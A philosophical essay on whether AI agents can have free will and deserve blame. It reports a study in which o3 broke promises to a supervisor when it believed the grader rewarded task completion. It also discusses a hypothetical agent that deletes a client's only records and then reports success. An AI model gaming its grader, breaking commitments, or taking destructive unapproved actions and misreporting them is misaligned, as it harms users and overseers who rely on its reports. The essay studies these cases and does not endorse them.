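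The argument relies on the philosopher Alfred Mele's account of autonomy. In one of Mele's examples, Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth has thought carefully for years about how to live, and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When he fails to persuade her, he hires brainwashers, who secretly replace her values with a copy of Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. Their minds are now alike in every relevant way, yet Mele holds that only Ann is autonomous. If he is right, autonomy depends on a person's past as well as her present state of mind.

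Beth had values for the brainwashers to remove, but a new robot has none. To cover agents like the robot, Mele imagines a devil who creates an agent with certain values already in place. The agent's psychology stops it from voluntarily doing anything that would let it remove or greatly weaken those values. Mele calls such values compelled, and he thinks an agent doesn't hold a value authentically if the agent is compelled to hold it and did not arrange the compulsion itself.

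Hakli and Mäkelä think robots resemble the devil's agent. A robot can learn much that its designers never foresaw, but without an objective it would do nothing and have no motive to learn. The designers therefore have to supply an objective, such as a reward function, which then guides everything the robot learns. If the robot can't shed that objective, they argue, its responsibility for what it does as a result is undermined. They defended the same view in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019).

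Some philosophers reject the verdict on Beth. Frankfurt held that people are responsible for acting on desires they identify with, wherever those desires came from. On his view, the dean has wronged Beth, but she is now responsible for neglecting her friends.

People don't choose their genes or their parents either. Hakli and Mäkelä accept that outside influences may also determine people's characters, but they answer that the kind of influence matters, and that programming is more like brainwashing than growing up. This distinction has some merit. The dean gave Beth no reasons she could dispute, but a mother who teaches her daughter to share can give reasons, and the girl can argue, try the advice out on her friends, and one day reject it.

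But Hakli and Mäkelä add that, on Mele's account, compulsion doesn't have to come from an agent, which makes it harder to exempt people. A baby wants milk, warmth and company before she has any control over her mental life, and she can't later decide to stop wanting them. Evolution gave her these desires much as the devil gave his agent its values. If compelled desires undermine responsibility for everything that results from them, a great deal of human wrongdoing is excusable.

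People may be able to shed the values that lead them to do wrong. Hakli and Mäkelä imagine the son of a tyrannical soldier who takes on his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he begins to feel uncomfortable, questions his aims, and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether we can even imagine this happening to a robot. The example suggests that the ability to change one's values is what matters, so having a designer would matter only if it prevented such a change.

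### Steering a machine and building one

A machine built with certain values is different from a machine that someone is controlling, though the two are easy to confuse. Wolf (1981), in *The Importance of Free Will*, imagined an android that seems exactly like a person, although a programmer controls its choices and even its thoughts from moment to moment. She compared the programmer to a magician with complete power over another person's mind and body. Wolf concluded that it would be irrational to resent the android or feel grateful to it, because it is "only a vehicle for carrying out the plans" of its programmer.

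Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, a teaching page that quotes Wolf at length, objects that this programmer is an operator, like someone on a ship driving a vehicle along the sea bed. If the android plays a cruel prank, it makes perfect sense to be angry, because the prank is the operator's. But if a programmer wrote the instructions once and then left, and the android still behaved just like a person, we would have the same grounds for treating it as an agent as we have for treating one another that way.

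The page then gives an argument that would also exclude the second android. Ted, a paranoid survivalist, rigs a gun with string so that it fires at anyone who opens his door. Later he builds a robot that compares visitors' faces with a list of friends and shoots anyone who isn't on it. The robot adds people to the list when it sees Ted talking to them in a normal tone. One day it kills a substitute postman. We would send Ted to a secure hospital, but we would scrap the robot, just as we would the string and the gun. The argument concludes that a machine has only derived agency, because somebody designed it, and that a real agent needs original agency. On this view, learning from rewards makes no difference, because the agency then derives from whoever gives the rewards.

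Ted is certainly to blame, but that doesn't determine whether the robot is an agent. If a gangster brings up his son to shoot strangers, we blame the gangster, and the son is still an agent. Ted's robot can't tell a postman from an attacker or consider whether it should shoot anyone, so we don't blame it. The lack of these capacities would matter just as much in a robot that nobody had designed. If Ted had built the conscious, reflective robot that Hakli and Mäkelä imagine, it would be much less obvious that we should scrap it.

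Language-model agents can resemble either android. An agent whose user dictates and approves every command is a little like Wolf's puppet. If the user instead gives one instruction and leaves, the agent may take hundreds of steps that nobody dictated, relying on tendencies its developers trained into it months before.

### A learner that only likes cheese

Chandra Sripada, who works in philosophy and psychiatry at the University of Michigan, has a different reason for thinking that machines can't be responsible. In the 2026 talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada argues that no agent built on reinforcement learning can truly deserve blame, because of what a reward function is.

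Suppose a learner gets a reward of 10 for reaching cheese and 0 for reaching grapes. With experience, it settles on the moves that lead to the cheese. It could still reach the grapes by mistake, or because someone had swapped the two and it had not yet found out. But if it knows where its moves lead and makes no mistakes, it cannot choose the grapes.

The learner can't learn to prefer grapes either. Learning requires a standard of success, and this learner's standard is its reward function, which assigns grapes a reward of 0 however many the learner eats.

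If the agent's reward function favours cruelty over kindness, the agent can't knowingly and competently do the kind thing, and it can't acquire through learning a reward function that would lead it to be kind. Sripada thinks that, intuitively, such an agent isn't morally responsible for being cruel.

Earlier arguments against responsibility made larger claims than Sripada's. Peter van Inwagen argued that if the distant past and the laws of nature settle everything we do, we aren't responsible for any of it, because we control neither the past nor those laws. Galen Strawson argued that to be responsible for an action, a person would also have to be responsible for the desires and principles that led to it. Sripada's argument doesn't depend on determinism or on Strawson's requirement.

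Sripada considers several ways to rescue the agent. Putting it in a larger world would let it plan and deliberate, but only about how to get cheese. Randomness could make it take the grapes now and then, but this would only make it less predictable. Engineers could let it choose between reward functions, but it would need a higher-order reward function as its standard for choosing, and somebody would have had to fix that in advance.

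Moral reasoning can lead an agent to correct its moral mistakes, but it doesn't motivate every agent to act on the conclusion. Imagine an agent that is rewarded for doing whatever morality requires. It starts with the principle that it may deceive others for its own benefit, asks, as Kant recommended, whether it could will this as a universal law, and gives the principle up. A second agent, which is rewarded for serving its own selfish interests, could go through the same reasoning and agree with every step. But the conclusion wouldn't motivate this agent, which could not knowingly and competently act on it.

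Another reply is that agents with different aims might converge in time, as beliefs do. Two people who start with very different opinions will come to agree if they see enough evidence, provided that neither begins completely certain. Sripada answers that beliefs correspond to the learner's estimates of what each move will bring, rather than to its aims. Those estimates change with experience. The reward function corresponds to accuracy, the standard by which we judge beliefs, and no amount of evidence replaces that standard.

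Sripada thinks it plausible that people are reinforcement learners too, though this is still an open empirical question. If we are, we can't truly deserve blame either. People do come to care about new things, but Sripada explains this by what they were born liking. A boy may grow attached to the Detroit Lions, an American football team, because he enjoys being with his father and watching athletes, and he was born liking those kinds of thing.

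The mercenary's change of heart fits this account. He turned against killing because it had begun to make him uncomfortable, so he already had a standard by which a life of killing went badly. A robot whose reward depended on more than winning battles could also discover that its life was going badly by its own standard. If the robot is excused because its reward function is fixed, then a man who never had the mercenary's doubts and went on killing is excused too.

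One weakness in the argument is its use of the word "cannot". When the authorities told Martin Luther to renounce his criticism of the Church, he allegedly said that he could do no other. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, says that Luther was literally able to renounce it, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. Perhaps the learner likewise "cannot" take the grapes only in the sense that it likes cheese more. We don't usually excuse cruel people just because cruelty is what they like best. Sripada could reply that we assume they could have learned to be kinder, and that blaming them would feel different if we knew they could not. Philosophers who think blame is a response to what a person cares about would still blame them.

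### Whether trained models pursue their reward

Sripada assumes that the learner continues to choose by its reward function. This may not be true of a language model. Its developers use rewards to train it, but the finished model usually receives none when customers use it. Its goals then depend on how training shaped it.

Training can give an agent a goal that its designers did not expect. In one well-known experiment, researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Similarly, if Sripada's learner had always found its cheese on the right, it might have come to pursue the right-hand side, and it would then go there competently even when it found only grapes.

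In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models pursue reward. This is hard to measure because one model may try to do what its developers want while another tries to please the grader, the automated process that scores its work. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different large set of invented documents such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

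They ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. With a late version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed it rewarded honesty. With an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had apparently become much more sensitive to what it thought would earn a high score.

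Tests on matters of pure style gave a similar result. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences during training, such as for single or double quotation marks, when these conflicted with the preferences of users or OpenAI's leaders. Their behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader. The size of the trend varied between sets of tasks.

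This makes Sripada's assumption partly true of language models. Højmark and colleagues stress that a model can earn high rewards without representing reward, and that the same model may think about graders on coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation. But further reinforcement learning made these models more like the cheese-seeking learner. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to cheat also raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 percentage points to 86.

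Sripada's argument would not apply to a model that came to pursue something other than its reward, but the model would not have chosen that other aim either. Someone who thinks machines aren't to blame for their values would then have to rely on the argument about their history.

These results also count against the idea that machines only do what their makers intended. OpenAI did not intend to build a model that breaks promises whenever it expects a higher score for doing so. Similarly, a child who gets sweets for saying sorry may learn to say sorry whenever she wants sweets.

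The researchers' method suggests a better reason for treating machines differently. They gave a model false beliefs by adjusting its internal settings, without persuading it, which is close to what the dean did to Beth. Developers can do this repeatedly to any model they control, but no parent can do it to a child. This difference would remain even if evolution had given people values as fixed as any machine's.

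### Three conditions for free will

List thinks we should decide whether a machine has free will by the same test we use for people. On his account, a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- *Intentional agency*: it acts in a goal-directed way, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: there are different courses of action it could take.
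- *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires and intentions are what make the difference to what it does.

These conditions match distinctions that courts already draw. Someone who plans a crime with a clear head meets all three, unlike a sleepwalker who hurts somebody. A judge doesn't ask whether the accused could break the laws of nature or had control over everything that formed her character.

List decides whether a machine meets the conditions by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to think it does. He treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence of a real capacity, much as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists. Dennett instead treated that success as what makes something an agent.

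List argues that when we explain what a machine does by its beliefs and goals, we assume that it has alternatives. Someone who asks why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction wants to know why it drove on rather than stopping. To answer in terms of the car's goals, we assume that both were options, compare them, and show why one ranked higher. Economists make the same assumption when they explain shoppers' choices.

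A mental state causally controls an action only if the agent wouldn't have acted without it and would have acted the same way with it in similar circumstances. For example, the agent that ordered a replacement vase wouldn't have placed the order without the goal of replacing the vase, but with that goal it would have done so even if the shop's website had looked slightly different. The exact pattern of numbers inside the network explains less, because many other patterns would have led to the same purchase.

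A critic may say that the agent had no alternatives, because its program was deterministic and so its exact internal state settled what it would do next. List replies that possibility depends on the level of description. The description "it wants a vase and has found two suitable shops" is true of an enormous number of exact states, some of which lead to one shop and some to the other. Both purchases are therefore possible at the level of goals and choices, even if the circuits are deterministic.

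This reply will seem like a trick to anyone who thinks the agent was only ever in one of those states. List answers that a description of the circuits doesn't mention agents or choices, so it is the wrong place to look for free will. He says the same about brains, so a critic who rejects this answer for machines will need another one for people if human brains turn out to be deterministic. In a recent survey, almost 60% of philosophers described themselves as compatibilists, who hold that determinism and free will can both be true.

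List also denies that free will requires unpredictability. He dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict that he won't order it in a restaurant. The choice is still his, and they can predict it because they know his reasons.

### Agents that set some of their own goals

List doesn't say whether any current system has free will. In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025) uses List's conditions to argue that some do. His examples are Voyager, a language-model agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. In a passage that The Debrief quotes, Martela says "the best (and only viable) way" to explain their behaviour is to suppose that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions.

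Minecraft has no set goal that players must pursue. Voyager, an agent that plays the game, works from the long-term goal of "discovering as many diverse things as possible", according to *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023). It chooses smaller goals for itself and, according to *Voyager* (2023), improves its attempts using events in the game, error messages and its own checks on whether it has succeeded. When it has wood but no tools, knowing that it is looking for new things to make is far more useful for predicting what it will do than knowing how the network multiplies numbers. Martela therefore has a good case by List's standard. But people gave Voyager the goal of discovery, and it can't decide to give up that goal for another, such as building a house.

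Many machines don't start until somebody gives them a task. List doesn't think this matters much. He compares them to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year, and adds that a drone guarding a coastline for months could take plenty of initiative. Employees also work on goals that other people set. But an employee had goals of her own before she took the job, such as paying her rent, and she can resign if the job stops serving them, whereas nobody has to offer Voyager anything in return for exploring.

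Martela says these agents have "functional" free will, which he distinguishes from "physical" free will. List would drop the distinction because it may suggest that the functional kind is inferior. He holds that free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no separate physical kind that machines could lack.

The usual objection is that this view ascribes free will to too many systems. A simple chess program looks at every legal move and picks the one that scores best, which sounds like choosing between alternatives to reach a goal. Even a thermostat can be said to "choose" to turn on the heating because it "believes" the room is too cold. List replies that we should ascribe free will to a system only when treating it as a choosing agent explains it clearly better than anything else does. We can explain the thermostat as a switch, and the chess program as a rule that assigns a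 next position to every position on the board, so we shouldn't ascribe free will to either.

This works for the thermostat. It is less convincing for a strong chess program, because nobody can write out the rule for every position, and the only practical way to state it is that the program picks the move with the best score. List concedes in a footnote that an explanation that must mention the score may still involve choice. He could accept that a strong chess program has a very narrow kind of free will, since he allows that free will may come in degrees.

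The reply also makes our judgements depend on what we can currently explain. If researchers learned to predict language models from their circuits as easily as we predict a thermostat, List's reason for ascribing free will to them would disappear. Because he treats explanation as evidence, he can say we would have discovered that we were wrong to ascribe it. But neuroscientists might one day predict people just as easily, and we would then have to say the same about ourselves.

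*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, by two philosophers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, argues that List's conditions capture only the ability to pursue goals without being controlled moment to moment. They think the kind of free will that matters for responsibility also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values, and that this ability requires consciousness and feelings such as guilt. They worry that if List's conditions are treated as enough for free will, companies will escape blame by claiming that the system decided.

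List's account doesn't support that excuse for companies. He thinks great apes probably have free will too, but can't bear moral responsibility, because that also requires a capacity for moral thought. Martela likewise calls free will necessary but not sufficient for responsibility, although he suggests in Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* that moral responsibility may move from developers to the machine.

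It isn't clear that people can revise their ultimate goals either. If a woman gives up a goal because it conflicts with something she cares about more, it wasn't ultimate. If she gives it up for no reason, her new goal is arbitrary, and it's hard to see why that would make her more responsible. The mercenary seems to have revised his goals because he cared about something else. A language-model agent that refuses an order because obeying would hurt someone may be doing much the same. The difference is that its developers trained that concern into it and could later train it out.

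## Whether a machine can deserve blame

A bookkeeping firm asks a language-model agent to move its files to a new system by Monday. On Sunday night the new system runs out of space. To make room, the agent deletes a folder containing the only copies of seven years of receipts for one client, a baker. It then finishes the move and reports success. A month later the tax office asks the baker for his receipts, and he can't provide them.

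If a clerk had deleted the folder, the baker would blame her, and most people would think he was right to. It is less clear that he can blame the agent. The fact that its developers gave it its priorities doesn't excuse it on its own, since the clerk got many of hers from upbringing and evolution. We need to know which features make the clerk a fitting target of blame and whether the agent has them too.

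### Four conditions and a missing folder

Most accounts of responsibility start with control and knowledge. *När maskiner fattar beslut* (Hedlund 2020), a Swedish article on decisions by machines, sets out the usual version. A responsible person could have acted differently and knew, or should have known, what her action would lead to. Many philosophers add that she must be sensitive to moral reasons and able to answer for what she did.

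The agent seems to have had control, since it could have asked for more storage, or stopped and left a message. A sceptic may say that its program made the deletion inevitable. Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, answers this kind of objection with a thought experiment from Frankfurt. Black decides to shoot Jones, and does. Unknown to Black, scientists have put a chip in his brain that would have made him shoot if he had changed his mind. Black would have shot Jones either way, but he is still to blame because the chip never did anything. Zárdai concludes that a machine doesn't escape responsibility just because its workings determine what it does. The agent would have a much better excuse if an intruder had altered its settings that evening.

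Whether the agent knew what it was doing depends on what it had read. If the firm's backup program had wrongly reported that the folder was backed up, the agent would have the same excuse as a clerk who saw that report. If the agent read "only copy" in a note in the folder and deleted the folder anyway, it would not have that excuse. It might also have deleted the folder without checking for another copy. We blame clerks for that sort of ignorance, and the agent could have checked in a second.

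Sensitivity to moral reasons is harder to establish. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, divides it into three abilities: noticing the morally relevant features of a situation, treating them as reasons for or against an action, and changing one's decision accordingly. Her example is a man choosing between a quick way home that would injure a bystander and a slower one that would hurt nobody. He might notice that the bystander would get hurt and still not count that against the quick route.

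We could test the agent by changing what is in the folder. If it would have deleted a hospital's allergy records just as readily, moral reasons don't affect it, and blaming it makes no more sense than blaming a vacuum cleaner. If it usually stops in such cases but failed to this time, it is more like the clerk, who can respond to moral reasons but didn't. The firm can run this test hundreds of times on an agent, but not on a clerk. The results may show, though, that the agent responds to the wording rather than to the baker's interests, for example if it stops for "only copy" but carries on for "no other copy exists".

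The agent can also give some answer for what it did. When the firm's owner asks, it may write that it needed space, judged old receipts least likely to matter, and should have asked first. That explanation may be inaccurate, but so are some of the explanations people give for their own actions.

So a good agent could come close to meeting all four conditions, as far as anyone can tell from its behaviour. Those who still think it can't deserve blame must hold either that the conditions leave something out or that meeting them takes more than the right behaviour.

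### What resentment responds to

P. F. Strawson approached blame from the point of view of the injured person. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), he discussed what he called the reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude, indignation and guilt, which are responses to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that people show one another. If a man treads on a woman's hand while trying to help her, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but she has reason to resent him only if he acted out of contempt.

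Learning more can make her resentment inappropriate in two ways. He may have an excuse, such as not having seen her hand, or he may be exempt because he is a small child or is psychotic. Strawson thought that we take an "objective attitude" to an exempt person, as someone to manage, treat or train. The false backup report would give the bookkeeping agent an excuse, but the dispute about machines is over whether they are all exempt.

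Gary Watson, and later David Shoemaker, argued that responsibility comes in different forms, and that someone can have one without the others. Shoemaker distinguishes three:

- *Attributability*: the action expresses the agent's character.
- *Answerability*: the action reflects the agent's judgement about what there was reason to do, so we can ask the agent to justify it.
- *Accountability*: the action shows how much regard the agent has for other people, so we can demand more regard and be angry when we don't get it.

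The deletion is attributable to the agent if the agent regularly puts finishing a job above other people's property. The agent is answerable for the deletion to the extent that its reasons are real and open to criticism. But the baker's anger assumes that the agent is also accountable. He thinks it treated him as if he didn't matter, and it may be a mistake to expect a machine to treat people as if they matter.

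### Does blame require feeling?

An old and popular view is that only conscious beings can be accountable. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, gives an argument of this form:

1. A moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and to know right from wrong.
2. Both abilities presuppose consciousness.
3. So something that isn't conscious can't be a moral agent, and we can't sensibly hold it accountable.

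Few people would reject the first premise outright, so the argument depends on the second. Himma supports it by saying that praise and censure are rational only towards beings that can feel emotions like pride and shame. But this is about the effect of blame on whoever receives it, and doesn't show that choosing or knowing requires consciousness. People also blame the dead, who can no longer feel shame, as when a woman blames her late father for gambling away the family's house. Himma could answer that her father could feel shame when he placed the bets, but we would still need to know why that ability made him responsible.

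Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, offers a reason. Véliz imagines creatures that behave exactly as we do, giving to charity and betraying their friends, but feel nothing at all. She thinks that algorithms resemble these "moral zombies", and that neither can be responsible:

1. Only something that can act for moral reasons can deserve blame.
2. Acting for moral reasons requires valuing things and understanding what it is to hurt someone.
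3. Something that has never felt anything can do neither.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms can't deserve blame.

Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it hurts. The zombie steps back, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to her reason, since it has never felt pain. Similarly, if the bookkeeping agent feels nothing, it at most treated the baker's livelihood as a listed item with a number assigned to it.

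Some of Véliz's other remarks about algorithms are out of date. She wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that a chess program with moral objections to its work could at least shut itself off in protest. Language-model agents now change their plans when a user explains why they should, and sometimes refuse tasks on moral grounds. Véliz's argument therefore has to rely on the premise about feeling. Replying that such an agent only does what its training led it to do would not be enough, because training also shapes people.

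Semler rejects that premise. A man who has never been a refugee can understand why it matters that someone else is one. We can understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we can't imagine what its suffering is like. Véliz accepts that nobody needs to have felt every kind of pain, and says that some experience of pleasure and pain is enough. Semler doubts that a little experience helps as much as Véliz suggests. Having been sad doesn't mean that Mel understands depression, and a depressed friend could fairly criticise her for thinking it does.

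Semler acknowledges that all her examples involve people who have felt something. Nobody has yet met anything that clearly understands morality without feeling, so she claims only to have shifted the burden of proof. Still, not knowing what harm feels like would be a poor excuse for deleting the baker's folder. Anyone who knew that the baker could lose his business, and that this would seriously harm him, had enough reason not to delete it.

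Gudmunsen (2023) argues in *Artificial Moral Agency* that consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency, because we competently recognise moral agents without knowing who is conscious. An obvious objection is that we do know other people are conscious, so Gudmunsen restates the argument for non-humans, whose consciousness is much less certain. For example, people may be unsure whether a crab is conscious, but they don't need to find out before deciding not to blame it for pinching someone's toe. Such cases don't settle the question. We can excuse the crab because it has no moral concepts, and still think that a creature with moral concepts would also have to be conscious before we could blame it.

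Gudmunsen drops the consciousness requirement but still concludes that no machine is a moral agent yet. A moral agent must be autonomous and respond adequately to moral reasons, and current machines don't meet both conditions. For instance, a system that reaches good moral verdicts by deferring to other people's judgement isn't responsible for those verdicts. Gudmunsen thinks the most promising solution is to let artificial agents evolve.

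Zárdai instead assumes that a machine with all the other capacities needed for responsibility would also be conscious, so nobody would have to decide whether to blame a machine that had those capacities but lacked consciousness. Zárdai also argues that it would be cruel to create a machine with all these capacities and consciousness and send it to war, which suggests that we could wrong a machine that could deserve blame.

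### Punishing something that can't suffer

Robert Sparrow, in "Killer Robots" (2007), argued from punishment:

1. Something can be morally responsible only if it is possible to punish it.
2. It is possible to punish something only if it can suffer.
3. Machines can't suffer.
4. So machines can't be morally responsible.

The premise about suffering is plausible. Véliz says that locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging", because losing freedom is a punishment only for someone who values it. But corporations may be a counterexample. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, observes that we fine them although they are unlikely to respond to punishment as a person would. Sparrow could reply that a fine hurts the corporation's owners.

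The link between responsibility and punishment is weaker. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, uses the philosopher Angela Smith's distinction between being culpable and being an appropriate target of active blame. A bank robber who dies of a heart attack during his getaway can't be punished, but he still did wrong by robbing the bank. Likewise, punishing the bookkeeping agent may be pointless whether or not it was culpable.

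### Whose purpose the deletion served

Deborah Johnson reached a similar conclusion without relying on pain or punishment. In "Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents" (2006), she argued roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent acts on intentions that it freely forms for itself.
2. A computer system's behaviour serves purposes that come from its designers and users.
3. So computer systems are components of human moral action, and aren't moral agents themselves.

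Johnson didn't think this made machines morally neutral. A landmine, for example, can still kill long after the people who laid it have left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) likewise emphasises that artefacts affect what people decide and how they decide it.

The second premise fits a pocket calculator well, but it is less clear how it applies to the deleted folder. The firm wanted its files moved and would never have agreed to the deletion, and the developers presumably didn't want it either. Johnson could say that the deletion was a means to the firm's end, and that tools often do damage while serving their owners' purposes, as when a chainsaw cuts through a hidden cable. But the chainsaw didn't find the cable, read a label on it and decide that it could go. Other people gave the agent its ultimate purpose, as often happens with a clerk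 at work, but the baker is complaining about the means the agent chose.

Johnson's view is more convincing as a warning to look at the people behind the machine. Somebody at the firm gave the agent permission to delete files, and that person could escape blame if everyone blamed the software. Véliz gives this risk as her more important reason for refusing to call algorithms moral agents. It is a good reason to investigate the people involved, but it doesn't show that the agent can't share the blame with them, since two people can both be fully to blame for the same fire.

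### Responsibility with fewer requirements

Floridi and Sanders avoided most of these disputes by separating accountability from responsibility. For them, an agent is morally accountable for some good or evil if it is the source of that good or evil, whereas responsibility also requires the right mental states. They compared artificial agents to search-and-rescue dogs. A dog that saves a life is the source of something good, but to the dog the rescue is a game, and we don't hold it responsible.

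By this definition, the bookkeeping agent is accountable for the baker's loss, and nobody has to decide whether it has a mind. But Shoemaker means much more by accountability, since his sense of the word involves regard for others. Véliz objects that anything we can identify as a moral agent must also be something we can evaluate as responsible. The disagreement is partly about words. The baker already knows the agent deleted his receipts, and the definition won't help him decide whether to resent it.

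Gogoshin sets lower requirements for responsibility. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays at a bar to watch the end of a match. His friend's resentment stings, so he keeps his next promise. He may now understand why promises matter, or he may just want to avoid another scolding. His friend can't tell which, and may not ask as long as he turns up. Gogoshin argues that praise and blame mostly train people to behave well in this way, so responsibility requires only the ability to follow moral norms reliably. On this view, a robot with this ability would be responsible and would belong to the moral community, whose members hold one another to moral demands. Gogoshin adds that requiring anything deeper would probably exclude many people.

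Gogoshin accepts the strange consequence that adults who constantly break moral norms lack the ability and so aren't really responsible. An agent could then be responsible for destroying a folder if it did so once in ten thousand jobs, but not if it did so every week. Likewise, a habitual swindler would have a better excuse than an honest man who cheated once. Most people would judge the swindler more harshly, which suggests that blame isn't only about reliability. We also care about people's reasons, even though we often have to guess at them.

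Many writers worry that machines will damage our practice of holding one another responsible if they can't take part in it. But Gogoshin argues in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* that such machines don't threaten anything we ought to value in praise and blame.

Tigard's proposal is more modest. As Gogoshin summarises it, a machine can be responsible in one form if it meets the requirements for that form, even if it doesn't meet those for the others. The baker could then criticise the agent as reckless, or ask it to justify itself, without expecting it to care about him. Tigard admits that this falls short of the responsibility we ascribe to people, and suspects that sanctions would work less well on a system more intelligent than we are. In a later article, Tigard explains that the proposal relies on two competing views of responsibility: that whether an agent is responsible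 depends on facts we can discover, and that it depends on how people react to the agent.

Behdadi and Munthe would rather stop asking whether machines are moral agents and ask instead how far to include them in practices that normally assume responsible participants. The firm could make progress this way, for instance by deciding whether an agent may sign off a client's accounts. But we would still have to ask whether machines are moral agents before including them in the practice of blaming, because we shouldn't blame anything that doesn't deserve it.

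### Retraining as punishment

Suppose the developers retrain the model so that it asks before deleting anything. Floridi and Sanders listed modification as one way to censure a bad artificial agent, along with cutting it off from the network and deleting it without a backup. These measures resemble probation, prison and execution, so they can look like forms of blame.

The same measure can express blame in one case and not in another. A drunk driver loses his licence as a penalty, while a driver who develops epilepsy may lose hers without being blamed. Retraining is usually more like the second case. If a false backup report had misled the agent, the developers might still retrain it to check such reports, even though it had a good excuse.

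Retraining also changes the model for everyone who uses it, including thousands of firms where it never deleted anything it shouldn't have. That would be very unfair as a punishment, but it is sensible as a repair, and repairs don't have to be proportionate. A clerk could complain if the firm sacked her for losing one receipt, but nobody thinks the developers owe the agent the smallest adjustment that fits its offence.

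Gogoshin could reply that blame also trains people, which is partly true, especially of children. But parents usually hope that a child will see for herself why hitting her brother is wrong, and most adults would feel insulted if their friends treated them purely as animals to train. Hedlund distinguishes backward-looking responsibility, which concerns who did wrong, from forward-looking responsibility, which concerns who should make things go better. The developers can retrain the model for the next client's sake without deciding whether it wronged the baker.

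An angry owner might still delete the agent to punish it. He would be blaming it, as people blame a printer when they hit it, but that doesn't make the agent a fitting target for blame.

### When the agent apologises

Today's agents usually respond when someone blames them. Suppose the bookkeeping agent writes that it is sorry, explains why it should have asked, and offers to reconstruct the receipts from the baker's bank statements. Semler describes a similar case, a zombie that has harmed someone, knows that it did wrong, can explain why, and offers compensation. She sees no reason for its lack of feeling to stop us from holding it responsible.

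Others expect more from an apology. Gogoshin quotes the philosopher Coleen Macnamara, who holds that responding properly to blame means feeling guilty and expressing that guilt by making amends. The agent can make amends by reconstructing the baker's accounts, and the baker may value that more than anyone's guilt. However, the firm pays for the computing, so the agent gives up nothing by doing the work, and its next session may start without any record of the apology.

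Forgetting is the smaller problem. If a woman sincerely apologises just before an operation that erases her memory of that week, she has still apologised, though someone will have to remind her what she promised. A machine agent can keep notes for the same purpose.

A more serious objection is that the agent gives up nothing by apologising, but people make such apologies too. A call-centre worker who says sorry for a late train gives up nothing and has probably forgotten the passenger by the evening. Her apology can still count because she speaks for a company that can refund the fare and try to run its trains on time. The agent's apology can count in the same way if the firm stands behind it, but it is then the firm's apology rather than the agent's.

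Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that this one-sidedness is part of every exchange with a language model. We assess a model's words by human norms, asking whether its claims are true and whether it has good grounds for them. But the model doesn't take on commitments, because it doesn't belong to a practice in which others can challenge and sanction it and in which it bears the consequences of losing their trust. If the agent promises never to delete another folder and then does, the firm, not the agent, loses the client. Fenoglio adds that improving a model's abilities can't change this, because belonging to such a practice isn't an ability.

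People could still try to give an agent such a place. They could give it a permanent identity, a public record of its broken promises, and a fund from which it had to pay for any damage, and they could give less work to agents with bad records. Others could then challenge and sanction the agent, and it would lose money and work when they stopped trusting it. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could make a machine a participant in this sense. If they could, machines are excluded only because of how we have arranged things so far. If they couldn't, the most likely explanation is that losing money and work isn't bad *for the agent*, which would bring us back to Véliz's claim that something without feelings can't value anything.

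### The same act by a person and a robot

In *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, Ho asks whether it matters morally if an act is done by a robot rather than a person. Ho considers robots that follow moral rules reliably but have no feelings, consciousness or sense of self. People who judge moral agency by behaviour alone will tend to think the same moral reasons apply to such a robot as to a person in its place. Ho calls this view the equivalence thesis, and rejects it.

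Relationships can give one person a stronger reason to act than another. If a girl is drowning, and her father and a stranger can both swim well, either may save her, but her father has the stronger reason to. Ho thinks that people also have some reasons to help each other simply because they are human. In one example, Jane falls on the stairs, and Charlie, a stranger, sees that she is in pain and walks away. Jane resents this, because we expect a certain goodwill even from strangers. In another version, Charlie comes over, Jane waves him away, and he helps her anyway. Ho argues that the expectation of goodwill gives Charlie a reason to insist, although other reasons can outweigh it. A robot doesn't have this reason, so it may be wrong for a robot to insist even where Charlie may.

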